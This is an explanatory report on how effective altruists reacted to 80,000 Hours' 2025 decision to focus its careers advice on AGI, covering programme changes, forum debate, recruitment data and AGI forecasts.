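# Reactions to 80,000 Hours' 2025 shift from multi-cause careers advice to AI

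## What did 80,000 Hours change in 2025, and how large was the change?

80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that gives free research and advice to people who want careers that do a lot of good. Its name is the rough number of hours in a working life. It belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. They work on problems as varied as malaria, factory farming and the risks from AI, which they call cause areas. The movement has drawn mainstream attention, along with accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism, as AFP reported in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Much of its internal argument takes place on the EA Forum, a public discussion site where readers' votes on posts and comments add up to a score called karma.

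80,000 Hours is small but central to the effective altruism movement. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported that 59% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said it was important for getting them involved, a higher share than for anything else. In 2024 it had the equivalent of about 37 full-time staff and contractors, spent about $10.4 million, held 1,317 advising calls and listed 5,498 vacancies on its job board.

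### The announcement of 20 March 2025

In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Niel Bowerman (2025) told forum readers that the charity would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Bowerman, chief executive since January 2024, added in the comments that staff mostly used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI: a system that does as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

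80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, though the effort it put into AI had varied over time and between programmes. Bowerman gave three reasons for concentrating on AI now. Staff found it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AI were still forming, which left a limited time to influence the technology. And 80,000 Hours could help more people do so.

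The version of *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on 80,000 Hours' own site used the phrase "AGI by 2030" until January 2026. The phrase is now "within the next decade". According to a footnote, staff still find 2030 plausible but think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, though they give neither period more than a 50% chance.

The main change was that staff would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and less to build up the wider EA community. Old articles and podcast episodes would stay online, perhaps with less promotion. Staff would judge new work by asking, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Much work that is not about AI itself could still qualify, such as work on biosecurity risks that AI makes worse. Bowerman accepted that the decision would make other cause areas more neglected, called it a bet that might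 not pay off, and said that the charity would have a fairly high threshold for reversing it. He also wrote that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

According to staff, the change was not very big at the highest level, since the charity still advised on careers and still ranked AI first. Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours wrote in the thread that he did not see a clear break with the past, and his colleague Chana Messinger said that the charity had been discussing the move for more than a year. A commenter called Rockwell thought the change was much larger, writing that the 80,000 Hours of five years ago, "or even just yesterday", would no longer exist. Another, zdgroff, was puzzled by the announcement because only months earlier the charity had moved factory farming and war between great powers back up its list of problems, which looked like a step towards covering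 more causes.

### Two meanings of "cause-neutral"

Some of this disagreement was about the meaning of "cause-neutral". In EA, the term means choosing among causes only by how much good one expects to do. A cause-neutral organisation can therefore work on a single problem, as long as it would switch if the evidence changed. Many people in the thread instead used the term for advice that serves people across several cause areas, which is more clearly called "multi-cause".

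Under the first meaning, the shift is an example of cause neutrality. Jakob Lohmar, clearly using the second meaning, argued that a "cause-neutral" organisation ought to exist and that 80,000 Hours was the obvious one to fill the role. A commenter called Larks defended the shift using the first meaning, replying that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera, beach cleanups or 99% of possible causes and had always picked the ones it thought most important. Lohmar then granted that "in the important sense" the charity was still cause-neutral, and wished the announcement had said more directly that staff had changed their beliefs about which careers do the most good.

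80,000 Hours still calls itself cause-neutral in its current strategy statement (80,000 Hours, 2026), by which it means that its priorities and activities would change if staff no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the most pressing problem. This is consistent with its stated focus on "existential-scale issues" arising from advanced AI, but a student who expects "cause-neutral careers advice" to cover global health, animal welfare and AI evenly will have misunderstood the term. Lohmar's concession also leaves much of his case intact, because whether someone ought to provide multi-cause advice doesn't depend on what 80,000 Hours calls itself.

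### Programme by programme

On 4 April 2025, Bowerman posted a tentative list of what each programme would do, in response to questions received by both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA community. The shift affected some programmes much more than others.

The shift hardly changed the focus of 80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates. The service had always concentrated on AI because it had limited capacity. Its volume has since grown. In an August 2026 hiring post coordinated by Lucia De Santis, the charity reported 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, compared with 129 searches in all of 2024. All of this work is for organisations trying to make transformative AI go well.

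Advising had also favoured AI for years. Advisers already chose people partly for their interest in the charity's top problems, especially AI, and Bowerman expected the mix to stay much the same. Advisers would still speak to people interested in other top problems, such as animal welfare, but would set a higher bar for applicants whose main interest was not AI. By its mid-2025 review, 80,000 Hours had raised its bar for applications, which cut calls by about 20%, and had begun approaching people who could soon contribute to AI safety. The team then planned about 300 calls for the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the 2024 pace. These figures don't separate applicants interested in AI from the rest, so they don't show how many people with other interests the advisers turned away.

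The job board changed less visibly. Conor Barnes, who works on it, wrote in the thread in March 2025 that it was not then advertising all cause areas equally. It would still list jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but fewer of them, and staff would spend less time looking for them. In those fields, staff would rely on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. A job at a well-known global health charity would therefore still appear, but one at a young organisation that no evaluator had looked at might not, as 80,000 Hours concedes in its own review.

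The change was close to total for the website's writers. They planned to stop writing new articles on subjects outside AI safety and closely related topics, because each one would take the place of an article on AI. In the following months they published profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic AI misuse and "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over their work. New visitors would still be directed first to the career guide, which teaches a general way of thinking about impact, though Bowerman said the guide might introduce AI sooner.

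The video programme was new in 2025, so it had no earlier mix of topics to change, and it has made films about AI from the start. Its first film, a 34-minute account of the *AI 2027* scenario, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. Largely because of video, people had already spent more than twice as many hours with the charity's content in 2025 as in all of 2024.

The podcast has the best figures for measuring the change. Luisa Rodriguez, one of its hosts, said in the thread that about 12 of the 38 main-feed episodes in 2024 had focused on AI, just under a third. (The charity's review counts 45 interviews on that feed for the year, which would make the share smaller.) Bowerman put the figure for the previous two years at about 40%. Both gave a target of about 80%, which Rodriguez described as a tentative expectation for the next two years. In a late-2025 update on the podcast,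 80,000 Hours repeated the figure "for the foreseeable future". Several listeners replied that they now recommended the show less or not at all, and a member of the team said they had independently worried that it had become too narrow and repetitive that year.

There is only partial evidence on whether the podcast reached its target in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *2025 Highlight-o-thon* (2025), a year-end compilation, includes several guests on AI, but also Hugh White on what he would say to Americans and Ian Dunt on how Britain is governed. In a dated episode list from 80,000 Hours, 17 or 18 of the 22 new episodes between 13 January and 2 June 2026 (77% or 82%) are about AI, judging by their titles. The uncertain one is an interview about updating career advice "for the strangest time in history". The four that are clearly not about AI cover mirror bacteria, a ceasefire in Ukraine, global health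 and what makes for a dream job.

So the team was on target, at least over those five months. This is true even without the short explainers and narrated articles that now fill out the feed, since ten of the twelve full-length interviews with guests from outside the current staff are about AI. Episodes on other subjects have fallen from about 26 in 2024 to a 2026 pace of ten to thirteen a year.

Some episodes also fit the AI category only loosely. 80,000 Hours' *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* counts as AI, but it is an interview about biological weapons, and a listener who cares about pandemics would get a lot from it. The show's description has changed more than its contents. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours was still offering conversations about "the world's most pressing problems", but in the newer blurb it promises "the most important conversations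 about artificial intelligence".

### Staff, book and website by late 2026

80,000 Hours has grown while narrowing its focus. Its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports 50 primary staff. The 2024 figure of 37 counted full-time equivalents and included contractors, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but it is clear enough that the staff grew. Fifteen of the 50 worked in operations, twelve in career services (advising, headhunting and the job board), seven on the podcast, six on the website and four on video. A hiring post that Arden Koehler coordinated in May 2026 advertised eight more positions. In August the podcast team, by then renamed the studio team, had four hosts, up from two not long before.

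In May 2026 Penguin Random House published *80,000 Hours*, a new edition of the career guide by the charity's co-founder Benjamin Todd. It is the largest piece of general advice since the announcement. The charity had settled on the publisher in 2024, before the shift. In the announcement, Bowerman treated the book as an exception worth keeping because it was nearly finished and would extend the charity's reach. It is still a guide to a fulfilling career that does good, with two new chapters on AI, one about its effects on the job market and one about why it is the most pressing issue.

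80,000 Hours' website still covers causes other than AI. In November 2026 its main menu put "AI careers" next to the career guide, with a link to *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*. But the menu still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its "core problems", below loss of control over AI and extreme concentrations of power. It also listed nine AI-focused career paths and eight others, including journalism, nuclear security and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). A page's presence in the menu is weak evidence that it is kept up to date. 80,000 Hours published a new career review on US electoral politics in spring 2026 and updated its pandemics profile in May, but both subjects bear on AI by the charity's test.

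Some of 80,000 Hours' newest output isn't careers advice in the usual sense. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* presents lectures by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) addressed people who cannot switch to working on AI full time, and argued that public pressure could matter more than anything the AI companies do. Commenters in 2025 mostly expected 80,000 Hours to become a careers service with fewer subjects. By late 2026 it had done so, and was also campaigning about AI to a mass audience.

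### How the forum received it

In an archived copy of the thread from 13 April 2025, the announcement had 228 karma. A comment in which Rockwell mourned the old 80,000 Hours had 185, and one in which zdgroff argued against committing entirely to one cause had 158. Oscar Howie, chief of staff to the head of CEA, had 131 for a diplomatic reply in which he respected the decision and noted the gaps it would leave. The highest-scoring comment of unqualified support, by Agustín Covarrubias, had 51.

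Karma is only a rough measure of how many people agree, because users with more karma can cast heavier votes and people also upvote things they find useful or honest. Several critics thanked the charity for its openness, which may account for part of the 228. Forum voters also don't represent the charity's users, most of whom have never been part of EA. Still, active forum readers gave far more karma to regrets about lost breadth than to praise for the change. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because Covarrubias posted about ten hours before Rockwell.

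The two leading critics weren't sceptical about AI either. Rockwell found the new direction valuable and even exciting, but wanted it to have a different name and a lean version of the old service to continue. The commenter zdgroff worked on AI full time and agreed that AI risk was probably the most pressing problem. Covarrubias had worried instead that the bigger EA organisations would react too slowly as AI became more urgent.

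## What did critics fear that people outside AI would lose?

Rockwell mainly worried that nobody could rebuild the old 80,000 Hours quickly. In the comments under Bowerman's announcement, Rockwell listed what the charity had built up over thirteen years: well-tested advice across several causes, high search rankings, a known name and the community's trust. Newer and smaller projects could not match that in the short term, so promising people would find it harder to get into other fields. Rockwell argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity need to be doing their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. The old service could help them without first persuading them about AI.

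Cody Fenwick replied that these risks were real but that the downsides looked "less stark" from inside the charity. A reader who doubted that AI would matter much in the next few decades could still use the career guide and the pages on pandemics, nuclear weapons and factory farming. Staff had updated the biosecurity and nuclear material the year before. Fenwick also conceded that the charity might lose some of its traditional audience by narrowing its focus, which could even reduce its impact on AI.

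80,000 Hours' own figures support Rockwell's point that it would be hard to replace. It reported 6.6 million website visits in 2024 and about 560,000 newsletter subscribers at year's end, and it had spent $4.8 million on paid marketing in two and a half years. A new project could write similar articles, but it would start without those readers.

Fenwick's answer works better for general career advice, which goes out of date slowly, than for advice about which organisations are hiring or which approaches look promising. Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the career guide, pointed out that if AGI really was near, the old pages would hardly have time to go out of date. But staff now think AGI is more likely to arrive after 2030 than before, which would give the pages more time to become outdated.

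### Global health and the complaint about tone

Nick Laing wrote on behalf of people in global health and animal welfare who were committed to EA's principles but sceptical of AI safety work. Some doubted its record, some doubted that anyone could make much progress on the problem, and some expected AGI to arrive much later. Laing wrote that the decision could feel to them like a "kick in the teeth". A week earlier, Laing would have recommended 80,000 Hours to anyone thinking about their future, with a mild warning that it focused a bit too much on AI. Now Laing expected to point people elsewhere.

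Many people in the effective altruism movement prioritize causes other than AI. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary by the research group Rethink Priorities of about 1,850 survey responses, reports that global health ranks alongside AI as a top priority and that animal welfare has joined the top tier.

Laing also thought the announcement was "tone deaf". It was warm and upbeat, and didn't admit that the decision might hurt people. Its section on what the change meant for other causes left out what Laing saw as the main consequences, such as members feeling that a leading organisation no longer served them and fewer people finding their way into EA. A commenter, Jason, agreed that there was a "missing mood", while Manuel Allgaier found the post clear and sober. I think Laing's complaint was a little overstated, since Bowerman had said that other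 areas would become more neglected and that the bet might fail.

 That said, the announcement did not discuss the loss of new recruits to EA, which may have been the largest cost to the movement.

Bowerman apologised to Laing the next day, wished the post had done more to soften the hurt, and said that global health had been Bowerman's own way into EA. Arden Koehler, who leads the website team, had reviewed the draft mainly to make it clear and short, and regretted not doing more to show awareness of the costs. Two weeks later, Bowerman posted the programme plans, which included a statement that it was an "unspeakable travesty" for so much preventable suffering to go unaddressed.

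Laing said the reply made a big difference, but still disagreed with Bowerman about recruitment. Bowerman wrote that the charity's purpose "is not to get people into EA", and Laing answered that the charity played an enormous role in doing so anyway.

The practical loss to global health is probably smaller than the emotional hurt. As Jason noted, people already on a solid path to impact were not 80,000 Hours' main audience. The practical loss falls mostly on newcomers and on young organisations that now find it harder to get onto its job board.

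### Animal welfare and the podcast

A commenter called Maxtandy thought the new strategy could do active harm. Much AI safety work aims to keep humans in control of AI, but humans eat animals. Maxtandy thought many people might always prefer meat from an animal to identical cultured meat, much as some prefer art made by a person. If humans controlled a superintelligent AI and used it to vastly expand civilisation, hundreds of trillions of animals could suffer. Maxtandy believed that civilisation probably already does more harm than good once farmed animals are counted, so expanding it could be worse than the "doom" that AI safety researchers are trying to prevent.

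Fenwick replied that the charity talked about "making AGI go well" partly because staff worried about locking in harmful values as well as extinction. Work on avoiding such futures was within scope, though Fenwick had no settled view on how tractable it was.

Maxtandy also suggested that progress in the usual cause areas could help, because AI might copy human values. Fenwick disagreed, arguing that even halving malaria deaths within a year would not make AGI meaningfully more likely to be aligned. Fenwick's argument is convincing for malaria but less so for animals, because Maxtandy feared that AI would preserve people's present attitudes to animals, and animal advocates work partly to change those attitudes.

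Another commenter, CB, asked whether the charity had considered that most of the individuals AGI affects will be animals, including wild animals and invertebrates. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours answered that its definition of impact included non-human sentient beings and that it had no plans to change this. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours still counts the welfare of animals and of possible future digital beings, but animal welfare is not among the examples it gives of its focus, which are power-seeking AI, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks.

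For smaller causes, the podcast may have mattered more than the website. A commenter, Forumite, said that a single appearance could bring an issue new interest, talent and donations, citing Meghan Barrett's episode on insects. Forumite guessed that most listeners who acted on such episodes would not otherwise have put similar effort into AI, so dropping the episodes would hurt other causes a lot and help AI only a little, mainly by saving staff time.

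Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, agreed that the change would limit the show's ability to motivate work on other problems, and was sad to cover invertebrates, global health and wild animals less. Forumite was relieved that episodes on other problems would continue. Only four came out between mid-January and early June 2026, however, and judging by their titles, none was about animals.

### Student groups

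After the announcement, Noah Birnbaum, an organiser at the University of Chicago's EA group, expected to stop sending people to 80,000 Hours for career calls. The group ended its introductory course by asking participants to apply for one. Organisers had presented the calls as good for all types of EA careers, and had felt uncomfortable about this even before the announcement because they knew how much the charity favoured AI.

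A former organiser of the same group, henryj, called the shift a net loss for university groups. The former organiser said that the chance of a call with 80,000 Hours was a "powerful carrot", even though few students got one, and that the application exercises were useful in themselves. Groups would now need another source of advice for new members who had not yet chosen a cause.

Some replies treated the new clarity as an improvement. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours hoped students could now knowingly opt in or out of hearing the case for AI. Neel Nanda thought honesty about where the advice led was far better than "the mere appearance of openness". Laing agreed that things were clearer, but said sending an undecided student to advisers whose advice always led to AI would feel like a bait and switch. Binksmith suggested organisers offer a menu of advisers and add caveats when recommending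 80,000 Hours. Another organiser, akash, planned to keep using the career guide, and mentors in the group already held their own career conversations with students.

In a separate forum thread, an organiser asked whether groups should still recommend the advising service. Huon Porteous, who runs it, replied that the application took about ten minutes and had two substantive questions, on which problems the applicant found most pressing and which careers they were considering. Porteous thought these were worth answering even for applicants who would be rejected, but acknowledged that rejection has costs, having been rejected by the service while organising a student group. Another commenter advised groups to recommend advising calls only to students who were leaning towards AI or might suit it.

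The higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI also applies to undecided students, the people henryj was worried about. Calls were already scarce in 2024, when 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held about one call for every seven. It has since launched a trial version of an AI adviser that it says can help people explore jobs and get career advice. The adviser could reach many more students, but it does not provide the personal conversation that groups were offering.

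A commenter called huw asked about people who, like huw, accept the case for AI safety but would find the work too stressful. Koehler replied that the charity had no official guidance on this, and that such stress was one reason not to recommend AI safety to everyone.

Student groups have not visibly shrunk since the shift. Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* (2026) that about 700 people completed introductory courses at groups in CEA's main support programme in 2025, up from about 650. At groups in its smaller pilot programme, the number rose from 113 to 235. CEA was also supporting more groups, and these figures do not show whether graduates found good career advice afterwards.

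### The route into effective altruism

Critics feared that fewer people would discover EA, and this fear had the most data behind it. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) found that 13.5% of respondents had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours, and that 58.0% called it important for getting involved. In the 2024 survey, the figures were 15.8% and 59.2%. Almost a quarter of the newest members had first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours.

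These figures are somewhat inflated because 80,000 Hours sent many people to the survey. Without those respondents, the 2024 figures fall to 11.5% and 53.2%. Even then, more people named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved than named anything else.

Critics sometimes drew stronger conclusions from surveys than the data support. Barbe warned that the shift risked cutting the supply of "effective do-gooders" by 13.5%, but this assumes that the charity would no longer introduce anyone to EA and that none of those people would find it another way. The commenter zdgroff cited a survey finding that about 30% of EAs would not have joined if the movement had not focused on their top cause. But that question was about the whole movement dropping a cause, not one organisation, and some of the 30% presumably had AI as their top cause. A majority of respondents thought they probably would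 have joined anyway.

A few days after the announcement, Koehler guessed that the charity's contribution to EA's growth would fall "at least slightly". Student groups might recommend it less, and it might sometimes send readers to the AI safety community instead of EA. But it would keep linking to EA events and the forum, and a more urgent message might attract older people and those already interested in AI. Messinger was more worried and called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", but thought it was worth taking.

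### Would broader advice bring more people into AI?

Laing and Barbe argued that the shift could backfire even for someone who cared only about AI. Barbe had found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good through work and would have skipped a site about AI careers. After years of contact with EA, Barbe came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave more to AI than to any other cause in the year before the shift.

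Barbe's path is common. The EA Survey found that about 60% of longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, previously prioritised a different cause. But many of them joined when AI risk sounded more speculative than it does now, and the figure does not show how many people who came for other causes never became longtermists.

The argument depends on whether a narrow site's higher success rate makes up for its smaller audience. To use invented figures, suppose a broad site has 1,000 readers and 5% of them move into AI, while a narrow site has 400 readers and 10% of them do. The broad site produces 50 people for AI and the narrow one 40, even though the narrow site's rate is twice as high. The broad site's audience is 2.5 times as large, so the narrow site would need 2.5 times the broad site's rate, or 12.5%, to break even.

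Timing can reverse the result. If 15 of the broad site's 50 people took Barbe's slow route and arrived too late to matter, the narrow site would come out ahead, 40 to 35. The broad site might also send 30 readers into global health or animal welfare, which would count for a lot unless only AI matters. A headcount could also mislead in either direction if, as 80,000 Hours assumes, a few people often account for much of the impact in a field.

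Nobody has published the real conversion rates. The audience may not even have shrunk, since 80,000 Hours' AI videos brought in millions of viewers in 2025. However, the organisation suspects that its podcast audience on YouTube is less engaged than its listeners elsewhere.

Barbe proposed only that 80,000 Hours keep its broad branding while spending most of its money on AI. This should cost little, since by the charity's own account an extra reader costs it almost nothing, though new articles on other causes would take up writers' time. 80,000 Hours has kept much of its broad branding, so someone like Barbe could still find it today. The remaining danger, described by a commenter called titotal, is that a visitor who searches for "ethical career" will see that almost everything recent is about AI and leave.

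### Evidence since the shift

No published evidence isolates the shift's effect on how many people join EA. In its September 2025 review, 80,000 Hours said that it "continued to be a top entry point into the EA community". But the survey behind this claim opened in December 2024, and its results came out four days after the shift was announced, so respondents were describing 80,000 Hours as it was before the shift.

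Li and colleagues found that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after two years of moderate decline. This suggests that interest did not suddenly collapse. But CEA had expanded its events and outreach, and people who took part in 2025 may have discovered EA through 80,000 Hours years earlier. The number of people logging in to the EA Forum, which CEA also runs, rose by only 1%.

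Visits to 80,000 Hours' website fell in the second half of 2025, and its newsletter grew more slowly. The charity attributes both mainly to a cut in marketing, which it made after finding that its adverts were not attracting promising users cheaply enough. The cut came within months of the shift to AI, so the traffic figures cannot be used to separate their effects.

The next EA Survey should help show whether 80,000 Hours is bringing fewer people into EA. One of the survey's researchers predicted that the number of people first hearing of EA through 80,000 Hours would most likely fall by less than 30%. A 30% fall would take the 2024 share of 15.8% to about 11%. But without the respondents whom 80,000 Hours sent to the survey, the 2024 share was 11.5%, so if the charity just stopped promoting the survey, the result could look much like a real loss of recruits.

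## Do short AI timelines justify the shift, and does it narrow the movement's thinking?

80,000 Hours accepted losses like these because its staff thought that AGI might come soon and that the best chance to influence it would come before laws and norms had settled. Bowerman added that the charity didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, let alone everything else. On this reasoning, the next hour of staff time would do more good on AI than on any other problem.

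The conclusion is only about where the next hour of work would help most. Someone could think AI is the most important problem and still expect a fiftieth article about it to help less than a new one on pandemics. The commenter Jason guessed at two assumptions that make the conclusion more plausible for a careers charity: that AI safety would have many new jobs to fill in the next few years, and that strong global health projects were mostly short of money. Careers advice can help fill those jobs, but it does little for a malaria charity that needs donations.

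Other supporters based their arguments on how an honest or well-run organisation behaves. Larks defended the shift as cause neutrality in action, and Neel Nanda preferred open advocacy to a show of balance. Jason replied to Nanda that an adviser can hold strong views without pressing them on people, as most therapists do, so a charity has to decide how far to steer people before it decides how open to be about doing so.

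The commenter calebp thought outsiders underestimated how hard it is to run an organisation whose mission doesn't match its staff's beliefs. The shift might make it easier to hire people who know a lot about AI. It also seemed much better to calebp than having most senior staff leave for another project and a very different team inherit the name. These are good reasons for a charity to act on its beliefs, but they would apply equally if those beliefs were wrong.

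### How the forecasts have fared

David Mathers admired the charity for doing what it thought was right even though it was socially awkward, but he objected to part of its evidence. Bowerman had cited an AGI forecast from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Mathers pointed out that under the forecast's rules, a system could count as AGI if it passed tests of coding and general knowledge, assembled a complicated model car and imitated a person. It would not have to carry out a project lasting days or weeks, or learn new tasks as fast as people do, so it might still be unable to replace an office worker.

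Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said the post included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. According to Fenwick, the Metaculus date moved from around 2057 in March 2022 to 2030 three years later. Bowerman also shared a footnote that staff had cut from the post for length, which noted that the question left out long-term planning. Mathers found this reassuring and didn't know of a better forecast to use.

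For the rest of 2025, forecasts moved away from the short timelines behind 80,000 Hours' shift. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts the charity's podcast, reported that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had slipped from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year. Among his reasons were that models had become much better at maths and code but not much better at chores like booking a flight. Much of their improvement also seemed to come from running them for longer on each question, which costs money every time.

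Then AI progress was faster than most predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

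Todd is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours and in March 2025 wrote the case for AGI by 2030 that appeared on its website. But the essay includes forecasts he got wrong himself, and the benchmark scores are public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found less underestimation in 2025, the year of the shift. The median forecaster expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%. The group's one large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where its forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is less true of 2025 than of 2026.

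In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published in July 2026, Wiblin expected AGI about a year sooner than he had in January and thought it plausible that AI companies would automate their own research by 2028. He also said that a hoped-for renaissance in AI mathematics had not arrived. It had arrived by October. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by then.

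AI was much weaker at messy work. In the same episode Wiblin described two real businesses that Andon Labs had handed over to AI managers. A café in Stockholm had gone from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months, and its manager had ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. A shop in San Francisco was down from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent. Wiblin still saw a real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s, partly because nobody knew how far training on maths and code would carry over to work like this.

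The charity's forecast has held up well, but it was modest, since Bowerman claimed only that AGI by 2030 was plausible. Wiblin argues that even 2036 would leave very little time to prepare for such a large change. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to ignore AI for now, but it supports a weaker version of the shift, because someone with ten years left can take Barbe's slow route through other causes and still move into AI in time to help.

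### Does faster mean more dangerous?

The commenter zdgroff accepted that timelines had shortened but doubted that the case for AGI as a threat to humanity's survival had become stronger. The commenter saw both progress and setbacks in safety, and some evidence that AI would improve gradually after reaching human level, which would give people more time to react.

Maxtandy and Fenwick debated the same point using a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters had put the chance of AI causing human extinction very low. Fenwick thought the results were out of date. Maxtandy found this reply odd because the superforecasters had already expected AI to advance quickly, with advanced systems by 2060, and had still seen little danger. Maxtandy thought news of even faster progress should raise their estimate of the risk, but not hugely.

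Todd's scores support Fenwick's position on the speed of AI progress, since superforecasters were among the slowest to anticipate it. They don't settle the disagreement about danger, because a forecaster can be wrong about when a technology will arrive and right about how it will behave. Faster progress does add some risk by giving safety researchers less time to work. How much it adds depends on how hard the safety problem is, and people who work on it disagree widely. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, described those who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 50% as a loud minority within AI safety. Most of the people Olvera knew in the field worked on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk.

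Olvera also wrote that AI safety had become big and well funded, with its own routes for bringing in new people. If other groups now recruit for AI safety, an extra hour of work from 80,000 Hours adds less than it would have in 2025. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements, but nobody has published figures on how many of those jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

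### Does putting AI first require longtermism?

Zdgroff also objected that ranking existential risk above global health and animal welfare seems to require longtermism, and perhaps a "fanatical" form of it, in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs a near-certain smaller one. Zdgroff was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, but thought a central EA organisation should give some weight to causes that don't depend on it.

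Robi Rahman disagreed, citing the writer Scott Alexander's argument that people don't need a theory about the far future to care that they and everyone they know might soon die. Zdgroff replied that this argument was about persuading people, not about comparing causes impartially. Michael Dickens agreed with Zdgroff, saying that work against factory farming looked much more cost-effective in the near term than work on existential risk, and that the charities GiveWell recommends probably did too.

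Greg Colbourn, who wasn't sure about GiveWell's charities, guessed that spending a few billion dollars on campaigning for a pause in AI development might buy the world an extra year, at roughly a dollar per year of healthy life. The arithmetic works if $4 billion buys a year for eight billion people, which comes to 50 cents each. But this assumes that the campaign is certain to succeed and that extinction is certain without it. If the campaign has a 1% chance of working and extinction has a 10% chance of happening, the cost is a thousand times higher, at $500 per year of healthy life. That would still be cheap for a rich country's health service, but it might not be better value than a malaria charity.

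Koehler thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanaticism, though this might require caring somewhat about future beings. Zdgroff called this reasonable and disagreed only mildly. A 5% chance of catastrophe is large enough to support Koehler's view. But careers advice influences individual careers, and the chance that one more person's career prevents the catastrophe is tiny. The 2024 EA Survey suggests that prioritising AI is linked to longtermism in practice. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that respondents who endorsed longtermism, or who favoured actions with a low probability of a very high impact, tended to give AI risks a higher priority.

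### The case for stopping AGI

Geoffrey Miller and Colbourn thought 80,000 Hours was too optimistic about AI. Miller supported more emphasis on AI risk but called it "catastrophically naive" to talk of helping the transition to AGI go well. He thought this assumed, without good argument, that researchers could solve alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), that countries could agree and enforce safety treaties in time, and that children could flourish afterwards. He also thought the charity had done harm by encouraging young people to join AI companies, which had hired them, advertised their concern for safety and raced ahead regardless. He argued that if nobody could build AGI safely, the charity ought to campaign to stop it.

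Koehler replied that working out how to pause AI fell within the new strategy. Koehler was less pessimistic than Miller about alignment, but more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to give up such a profitable technology. Bowerman gave Colbourn much the same answer and said there wasn't time to discuss it further. Colbourn wanted an argument that the transition could go safely, and wrote that many people in EA put the chance of disaster between 1% and 20% and had never properly justified the assumption that things would turn out fine by default.

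The request was reasonable, but the replies in the thread did not meet it and mostly compared levels of pessimism. The disagreement also affects career choices, because someone who follows Miller's advice would lobby for a treaty, while someone who follows the charity's might apply to an AI company.

At least one member of staff has since moved closer to Miller and Colbourn's position. In 2023 Wiblin declined to sign a well-known letter calling for a pause, but in July 2026 he said the benefits of slowing down were getting close to outweighing the downsides. By then more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking for an international effort to build the tools to control the pace of AI development.

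### Epistemic monoculture

Some critics worried less about whether 80,000 Hours was right to prioritize AI than about people no longer questioning that choice. They feared an epistemic monoculture, a community whose members share so many assumptions and sources that nobody corrects its errors. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, did not believe AGI was by far the biggest issue but considered that view defensible. Plaut disliked the impression that 80,000 Hours had finished working out how to do the most good, and thought EA was special because it treated this as an open question.

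EA as a whole is not a monoculture, at least on causes. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents to the 2024 survey rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority, and about the same share said so of global health. Asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents gave on average 35.0% to longtermist causes, 36.6% to causes that help people in the near term and 24.3% to animals. Even highly engaged members gave only 38.9% to longtermist causes. A movement this varied can contain a specialised careers charity without everyone thinking alike. But the survey predates the shift, and Bowerman suggested that the same bet might be right for other organisations too. If many organisations make the same bet, they could all be wrong at the same time.

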